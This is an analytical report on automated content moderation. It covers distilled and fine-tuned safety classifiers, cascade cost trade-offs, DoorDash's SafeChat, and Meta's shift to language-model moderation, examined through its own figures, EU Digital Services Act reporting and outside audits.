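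LR-Guard adds 32 special tokens to the end of each request, eight for each reading and 16 for the comparison. Training pushes the model's internal activity at these tokens to resemble the teacher's activity during the corresponding part of its reasoning. The model processes all 32 tokens in one pass and then gives its verdict. On one graphics processor, the teacher took 9.8 seconds per request and LR-Guard took 0.5, making LR-Guard 19.4 times as fast. With requests in batches of 50, it was 10.9 times as fast.

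This cost almost no accuracy. The researchers trained three versions, each on a different collection of requests to chatbots, and tested each version on all three collections. LR-Guard's F1 was never more than 1.4 points from its teacher's and was higher in six of the nine comparisons. The collection used for training made a much larger difference:

| LR-Guard trained on | F1 on Aegis 2.0 | F1 on WildGuardMix | F1 on ToxicChat |
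|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0% | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| ToxicChat | 79.4% | 73.8% | 83.7% |

On each collection, the versions trained elsewhere scored 6 to 15 points lower than the version trained on it.

In a direct test of resistance to evasion, the version of LR-Guard trained on WildGuardMix caught 96.7% of the jailbreaks in the WildJailbreak collection, slightly more than its teacher model did. The set of jailbreaks was fixed, and they may resemble the training data because several researchers worked on both collections. The study used requests to chatbots, so it offers little evidence about insults between users.

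An operator can ask LR-Guard to put its reasoning into words, but the model writes this text after the verdict and learned to write it by imitating the teacher. Better evidence that the hidden tokens affect the verdict comes from an experiment in which Islam and colleagues replaced the activity at those tokens with activity from a request with the opposite label. The model generally became less confident in the correct answer. F1 does not measure whether hidden reasoning avoids the extreme scores that make written reasoning hard to use at strict thresholds.

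### Fine-tuning on broader data

One response to a model doing worse on data from elsewhere is to train it on many sources. In *GuardEval*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) merged 13 existing datasets covering hate speech, social norms, medical safety, jailbreaks and ordinary conversations with chatbots. They converted all the labels to safe or unsafe and kept 106 finer categories. The merged dataset has about 166,000 prompts and 64,000 responses. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a general-purpose model with 12 billion parameters, on this data and called the resulting model GGuard.

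On about 6,700 held-out items from the collection, GGuard's macro-F1 on prompts was 0.832, compared with 0.641 for OpenAI's moderation service, 0.614 for LlamaGuard 3 and 0.713 for ShieldGemma, which the abstract leaves out.

GGuard had an advantage in this test because it was trained on the same 13 sources, including their labels for what is unsafe. One source labels a request for a plan to reconstruct the Taj Mahal as unsafe. Another has two "Needs Caution" prompts, one counted as safe and the other as unsafe. WildGuard scored 0.278, lower than the 0.33 a system would score on a balanced set by flagging everything. This suggests a mismatch in labels or set-up more than an inability to recognise harm.

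The researchers also tested three of the systems on five datasets from outside the collection:

| Dataset | GGuard | OpenAI's service | LlamaGuard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (includes harmless requests that sound dangerous) | 0.864 | 0.558 | 0.904 |
| PolygloToxicity | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| TweetEval | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| HateCheck | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
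| Average | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

GGuard's lead over OpenAI's service shrank from 0.19 to 0.08, and its lead over LlamaGuard from 0.22 to about 0.12. GGuard came first on only two of the five datasets. Its main advantage is that it never did very badly, while each of the other systems failed on at least one dataset. An operator who could pick the better of the two rivals for each dataset would match GGuard's average.

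Even these gains may be slightly overstated, because one of the 13 sources, MetaHate, merges more than 60 hate speech datasets and could contain some of the test posts. GGuard's score of 0.87 on HateCheck is also well below those of current general-purpose models, which exceeded 95% balanced accuracy in Wang and Song's tests.

Three sources, which supply about a quarter of the prompts, combine human and AI annotation, although the paper describes the benchmark as "human-curated". Fine-tuning on the data raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 on ToxicChat prompts from 0.33 to 0.81, but lowered that of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from 0.86 to 0.71 on WildGuard prompts and from 0.76 to 0.65 on BeaverTails prompts. WildGuard and BeaverTails were both among the 13 sources.

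Machlovi and colleagues mainly measured accuracy. HateCheck and XSTest also test some contextual understanding, and the jailbreaks and HateCheck's altered spellings test some resistance to evasion, but one overall score per dataset doesn't separate these abilities. The researchers also did not measure whether verdicts stay the same across paraphrases, which Pinneri and Louizos trained for directly. Training took little compute because it changed only a small set of added parameters, and it reused existing labels. The larger drawback is that the model applies a blend of 13 datasets' standards, and changing any of them means relabelling and retraining.

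### Sending only uncertain items to a better judge

A cascade uses the large model less often without changing it. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 10,000 are violations. Checking a message costs 1 unit with a small model, 100 units with the large model and 1,000 units with a human reviewer. The large model on its own catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent messages.

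In the cascade, the small model passes on 90% of the violations and 5% of the innocent messages to the large model, 58,500 messages in all. The large model still catches 95% of the violations it receives. Of the 4,950 innocent messages that the large model would wrongly flag, the small model also flags 4,000 and passes them on. In a third version, people review the 4,000 messages about which the large model is least certain, and correct 300 misses and 1,500 wrongful flags.

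| | Large model on everything | Small model, then large | Small, then large, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in units | 100 million | 6.85 million | 10.85 million |
| Violations cleared by the small model | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Violations missed later | 500 | 450 | 150 |
| Violations caught | 9,500 | 8,550 | 8,850 |
| Innocent messages wrongly flagged | 4,950 | 4,000 | 2,500 |

The cascade costs about 7% as much as running the large model on everything and makes fewer wrongful flags. But as with TikTok's router, the better judges never receive what the small model clears, here 1,000 violations, so even perfect judges could not push recall above 90%. In general,

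recall of a cascade = share of violations passed on × share of those caught

The small model limits robustness in the same way. If abusers respell their insults so that the small model passes on only half of them, recall falls to 47.5%, even if the large model classifies every respelling as accurately as the original.

The operator can make the small model more cautious. If it sent on 98% of violations and 20% of innocent messages, the cascade without human review would catch 760 more violations and cost 21.8 million units instead of 6.85 million. Catching each extra violation would cost about 20,000 units, as much as twenty human reviews. That could be worthwhile for threats but would be hard to justify for swearing.

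### DoorDash's SafeChat

The food delivery company DoorDash uses a cascade to check chat messages between customers and couriers before delivering them. According to *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025), an engineer's account on the company's blog, the first version had three layers. A free moderation service, set to a very low threshold, cleared about 90% of messages. A cheap language model cleared most of the rest, and a more precise one scored the last 0.2% from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. After several months, DoorDash used about ten million data points to train its own small model, which replaced the first two layers.

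The scores let the system vary the strength of its response. Pereira explains in her talk *SafeChat*, published in August 2026, that the system censors a swear word but delivers the message, blocks an insult, and for a threat also offers to cancel the order free of charge. This makes some mistakes less harmful, since wrongly censoring a word does less damage than wrongly cancelling an order.

According to Pereira, incidents caused by verbal abuse fell by roughly half after the launch. The 2025 account reports the same fall for incidents of low and medium severity. A drop in incidents is a better sign of success than a higher F1 on a benchmark, but this drop comes from a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and neither account reports how many innocent messages the system blocks.

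The accounts also differ on how many messages reach the language model. According to the 2025 account, the small model handles 99.8% of messages alone; according to the talk, less than 10% go further. With four million messages a day, that could mean 8,000 or nearly 400,000. The talk puts the share of unsafe messages at "a small single-digit percent". If that means at least 1%, a first layer that passed on only 0.2% of all messages would clear at least four in five of the unsafe ones. The estimate of unsafe messages came from an outside moderation service and may well be too high. Neither account reports the first layer's recall, which would be the most useful figure.

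DoorDash found one gap of this kind. Some users wrote abuse in abbreviations, which the small model cleared as safe. Pereira says it didn't matter whether the language model understood the abbreviations, because the messages never reached it. The company learned of such failures when complaints reached its safety staff. It then had to collect enough abusive abbreviations to retrain the small model, which is now in its ninth version.

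Context is easier to interpret in SafeChat than on a social network. Customers and couriers are usually strangers whose contact lasts between 6 and 40 minutes, so there is little friendly mock abuse to misread. DoorDash says the feature looks only at the content of messages and uses no personal information. The same design would probably make more mistakes with messages between friends.

Pereira's *After It Works*, the summary of another talk, describes using the language model's judgments to train the small classifier, to reduce delay and cost over time. If those judgments cover only messages that the classifier passed to the language model, training on them can reduce false alarms but can't help the classifier recognise the violations it clears.

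One remedy is to also send the large model a random sample of cleared messages. In the invented example, checking 1% of them would raise the cost of the two-model cascade by about 14%. The sample would contain about ten of the 1,000 missed violations, and the large model would wrongly flag about as many innocent messages, so people would have to check the results. Ten examples are enough to show that the first stage is missing violations, but probably too few to retrain it on a new abbreviation.

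## Meta's figures from 2025 and 2026, and what outsiders can check

Meta publishes far more about its moderation than DoorDash does. In early 2025 it made its existing systems for moderating Facebook and Instagram more cautious, and in 2026 it began replacing those systems, and many of its human reviewers, with language models. Together, these changes are the largest public test of whether a platform can wrongly remove less content without missing more violations.

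### Stricter thresholds in 2025

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in ten removals were mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company then switched off automated systems that were wrong too often, gave others more information, and required more confidence before removing content. For less serious violations, it relied more on users to report posts. By the end of March 2025, mistakes in the US had fallen by half. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

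Meta measures missed violations by prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating content. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% in the first quarter. Meta attributed this partly to people sharing more of it and partly to its work on reducing mistakes. It attributed a further rise in the second quarter to that work alone. By its own account, then, Meta accepted more missed violations in exchange for fewer wrongful removals, as a platform would expect when it raises its thresholds.

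A platform can make fewer mistakes by removing less content, even if its judgment doesn't improve. If it goes from removing 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, to removing 500, 75 of them wrongly, it halves its mistakes but its precision stays at 85%. Meta did remove less content in a range of policy areas, but its precision probably improved too. The estimate for December 2024 implies precision between 80% and 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first measured global figures, which were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram.

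The same report says that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This figure is much lower than one in ten because it measures the same mistakes as a share of all posts, not just of removals. Users posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter. Even if the total was only 200 billion, an error rate just under 0.1% could still mean nearly 200 million wrongful removals.

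### The switch to language models

Meta was testing language models in early 2025. One use was to take posts out of reviewers' queues when a model was highly confident that they broke no rules. This saves time, but, as in any cascade, reviewers never see the violations that the model wrongly clears.

In March 2026, Meta said that in early tests its newer systems had caught twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams, with an error rate more than 60% lower. It said the systems had also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. It also said they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages.

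If reviewers and the software judged the same posts, the result for sexual solicitation would mean both fewer missed violations and fewer wrongful removals, which no change of threshold could produce. Suppose reviewers catch 100 violations and 20% of their removals are wrong, so they also remove 25 innocent posts. A system that catches 200 violations, and 8% of whose removals are wrong, removes only about 17 innocent posts. But software can examine posts that nobody had time to review, so it could catch twice as many violations without judging any single post better. Meta did not say whether the reviewers and the software judged the same posts.

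The 98% figure describes coverage. The system can judge a post in Hausa, for example, but the figure does not show how often it will be right. Meta says it switches to a new system only after that system has consistently beaten the existing ones in all its tests, which include comparisons with its most experienced reviewers. Meta does not give the accuracy a system must reach or the results by language.

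Hutchinson reported that in June 2026 Meta planned to raise AI's share of content review from half to 90% by the end of the year. According to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), that target applies only to specific content formats.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. By the end of that period, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Nudity and sexual activity fell on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models. Most other kinds of violation stayed about the same, but violent and graphic content rose on both apps.

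Instagram's precision improved between the third quarter of 2025, when up to 13% of its removals were wrong, and mid-2026, when about 8% were. Facebook's precision barely changed over the same period. Meta's figures combine the decisions of human reviewers and all its automated systems, so they don't measure the precision of the language models alone.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company calculates these figures. People relabel a sample of the items Meta has acted on, and precision is the share they also consider violations. Sometimes two people label an item, and a third settles any disagreement. The sample includes several languages and covers most, but not all, enforcement under Meta's rules. The method is sound, but Meta supplies all the labels and publishes one figure per app. That figure would hardly change if a system wrongly removed a third of the posts it flagged in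 a little-used language.

### What prevalence can and cannot show

Violent and graphic content had more notable changes than any other category in these reports. The table shows its share of Facebook views and Meta's explanation for each change.

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and the work to reduce mistakes |
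| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training for reviewers and new labelling procedures |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share of views roughly tripled in 18 months, but this does not mean that Meta's systems became three times worse at finding such posts. Prevalence depends on how many violations people post as well as on how many the platform catches:

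prevalence ≈ share of views violations would get without moderation × (1 − share of those views prevented)

Suppose violent posts would get 1% of all views without moderation, and the platform prevents 90% of those views. Prevalence is then 0.10%. If a war doubles the amount of violent footage and the platform improves enough to prevent 92%, prevalence still rises to 0.16%. Meta's explanation for 2026 could therefore be correct, but outsiders cannot check it without an estimate of how much violating content people posted.

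Prevalence also differs from recall because it counts views. If Meta removes a post after a million people have seen it, that post counts as caught for recall but still adds a million views to prevalence. Meta can also lower prevalence by demoting a post without removing it.

Changes in labelling can affect Meta's figures as much as changes in moderation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, says that nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% because Meta had changed its reviewers' training and procedures. This apparent rise is about as large as the fall on Facebook that Meta later credited to language models.

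Meta said in the same report that it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. The next enforcement report showed the fall in nudity. Meta does not say how much of the fall, if any, came from the new method. If similar models remove posts and label the samples used to measure prevalence, a violation that both miss will stay up and go uncounted.

This could also hide poor robustness. If the insult from the running example reappears as "ur an 1d10t", it counts towards prevalence only if the labeller recognises it. Meta says that its systems adapt to new code words, emoji and slang, but none of these reports gives a catch rate for reworded violations. Meta could measure this by having people reword a sample of removed posts and reporting how many of the new versions the system catches. It could also report how often users whose posts it removed succeed in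 posting a reworded version, which would be closer to an adaptive test.

### What employees told the Guardian

On 25 November 2026, the *Guardian* published interviews with Meta employees who were much less positive about the new systems. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their claims that the AI often misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes posts that should stay up. The employees also described "skeleton teams" of remaining staff and said that users now have more trouble getting mistakes corrected. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them.

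Meta replied that in its latest tests, the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. These gains are much smaller than those it announced in March, which came from early tests on sexual solicitation. The November result is probably a better guide to the whole system because it is an average. If human reviewers removed 1,000 posts and were right about 900, a system with Meta's November results would remove 990 violations and 87 innocent posts, raising precision from 90% to about 92%.

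Meta and its employees could both be right. Imagine that 90% of reviewers' mistakes occur in languages where AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than they do, and the other 10% in languages where it makes 50% more. The overall number of mistakes would then fall by exactly 13%:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87

Users of the second group of languages would be considerably worse off, and the employees' criticism would be justified. The research on language gaps makes such a split plausible, but Meta's average cannot show whether it exists. Nor can the employees' account, because it gives no error rates and staff tend to hear about decisions that went wrong. Even if the software judges posts better than people did, the staff cuts could leave users with a worse service because fewer people would be there to correct its mistakes.

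*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), bdnews24.com's summary of the *Guardian*'s report, adds a count from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The summary does not include how many of the takedowns were wrongful or how many were AI decisions. Some of the increase may also be due to the group hearing about more cases as it became better known.

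### Error rates under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes platforms publish some of the missing detail. Article 15 requires them to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The European Commission says this duty has applied to all but the smallest providers since February 2024. Article 42 requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to break down their accuracy figures by official EU language.

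For the first half of 2025, Meta met this duty by reporting an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated actions that it later reversed. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives a combined rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram. The rates for users' posts are higher in every language, probably because the combined rate also covers other actions, such as account closures, most of them for breaking rules on fake or abusive accounts. During those six months, Facebook's software closed 105 million accounts in the EU and removed 19 million posts.

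Meta (2025) gives the equivalent figures for Instagram in a separate report, along with the number of reviewers who handle EU content in each language. The table shows some of the 24 languages.

| Language | Reviewers, both apps | Overturned on Facebook | Overturned on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,045 | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| German | 635 | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% | 6.6% |
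| English | 310 | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Dutch | 111 | 20.3% | 21.3% |
| Danish | 23 | 16.2% | 22.1% |
| Slovenian | 13 | 5.9% | 12.2% |
| Estonian | 3 | 6.4% | 16.8% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% | 9.1% |
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% | 9.9% |

These differences are large, but they are not a ranking of how well Meta's software handles each language. Spanish has the lowest rate of all 24 languages on Instagram but the third highest on Facebook. The apps share most of their rules and moderation staff, so the gap probably reflects the kinds of posts on each app, the classifiers each app uses, or how often people appeal.

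A low restoration rate can mean that mistakes are going uncorrected, because Meta usually has to learn of a mistake before it can reverse it, and not everyone appeals. A wrongly removed post may also be less likely to be restored if few reviewers speak its language. Meta calls the rate only a rough indicator, since some restored posts did break the rules and some mistakes are never reversed.

Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* shows what an outsider can and cannot learn from such data. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was removing more posts that broke no rules, but Davy could not calculate precision without knowing how many wrongly affected users had appealed. Meta has since begun to publish precision,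 but only as a global figure.

Appeals also differ by type of violation, as the next table shows for Facebook posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. Some appeals concern removals from earlier periods, so the percentages in the last column are approximate.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed by software | Appeals | Appeals that restored the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,000 | 55% |
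| Sexual solicitation and explicit language | 0.6 million | 78% | 100,000 | 58% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 197,000 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,000 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 120,000 | 16% |

In these five categories, appeals succeeded most often where software made most removals. Spam was an exception, with 99% of removals automated but only 27% of appeals successful. The table also shows that people still made most decisions about bullying in early 2025. The bullying rule would cover a victim's complaint that quotes an insult, so the figures provide little evidence of how well software handles such posts. Meta's plan would increasingly leave them to language models.

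### Precision and recall from eight platforms

The EU now asks platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall in a common template. The European Commission says standardised reports make it easier to compare platforms. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025.

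The platforms' own figures, in the first three columns below, make Facebook look much worse at finding violations than most of its rivals. But they also allow a check on what each platform counted. If all three figures describe the same set of items, the share of violations in that set must be

(1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
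|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, users' posts | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% | About 1% |

Facebook's software missed 48% of violations, so its accuracy of 100% must be a rounded figure, which is possible because violations were so rare among the items counted. For TikTok, about 96% of the items counted must have been violations. Violations cannot make up that share of everything people post on TikTok, so the company probably tested its software on posts that it had already flagged or that users had reported. Recall on such a set leaves out violations that nobody noticed. Facebook's recall of 52%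 may therefore be the more realistic figure, and it does not show that Facebook misses more than TikTok does.

Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall figures cannot all describe the same items, because that precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 89%. Snapchat may have averaged results from different countries. YouTube's recall would mean that its software missed nearly every violation, and a system that flagged nothing would have had the same accuracy. An unusual counting method seems more likely than a failure on that scale.

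Meta's precision figures in its EU reports are 96% and 97%, well above the global figures it published for the same period. Some of the difference may be because the EU figures cover only automated moderation. Subtracting the earlier overturn rate of 4.1% from 100% also gives about 96%, which may be a coincidence. But if Meta does calculate precision from reversals, it counts every mistake that nobody challenged as a correct removal.

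Facebook and Instagram were the only platforms to report these measures for all 24 official languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest reported by neither language nor country. Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language, since a Turkish post written in Germany would count towards Germany's figures.

### Who can check the verdicts

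Outsiders need the posts and permission to label them independently to check an error rate. The EU's public database of moderation decisions does not contain the posts. Eight platforms added 630 million entries to it in the second half of 2025, each describing the type of content, the reason for the action and whether software was involved. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram marked none of their entries as fully automated, although the platforms' own reports describe extensive automated moderation. Researchers therefore can't identify the decisions that Meta's software made alone.

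Article 37 of the Act also requires independent audits of the largest platforms. Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the law's most significant answers to disclosures that nobody could verify. Meta publishes the auditors' reports and its responses, but Davy thinks the first audits did not properly address how to measure the effectiveness of moderation. He sees more promise in Article 40, which gives approved researchers access to platforms' data, though this access has been difficult in practice. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access even to public data, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels says TikTok and Meta in breach of EU's internet transparency rules* (2025).

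Users in the EU can challenge individual moderation decisions before certified dispute bodies outside the company. In the first half of 2025, these bodies ruled on 241 Instagram disputes and reversed Meta's decision in 195 of them. Users choose which cases to bring, so the reversal rate doesn't measure Meta's overall accuracy. Meta reports that it implemented the rulings in 23% of disputes, which limits their value as a check.

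Appealing within Meta should become easier. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made Meta's commitments binding and gave the company four months to simplify how people report illegal content and challenge decisions. Reporting will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). If these changes lead more people to appeal, the overturn rate could rise without any increase in mistakes, so it may not be directly comparable with earlier years' rates.

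The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, has more access to the new system than most outsiders. In March 2026 the Board welcomed the move to language models because they could prevent wrongful removals, explain decisions better and improve moderation in languages with little training data. It also warned about bias, invented facts, and difficulty with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and questioned whether the system would protect human rights in a crisis. It asked for independent oversight during the transition and for enough data to assess performance.

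In October the Oversight Board opened an inquiry, which it announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It asked the public how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, how well the models handle smaller languages, and how to test and audit them. It did not ask specifically about robustness to rewording, although answers to the question about testing could cover it. The Board will also draw on early access to Meta's system, but that access is confidential. In the announcement, the Board promises guidance for the whole industry but does not mention publishing Meta's error rates.
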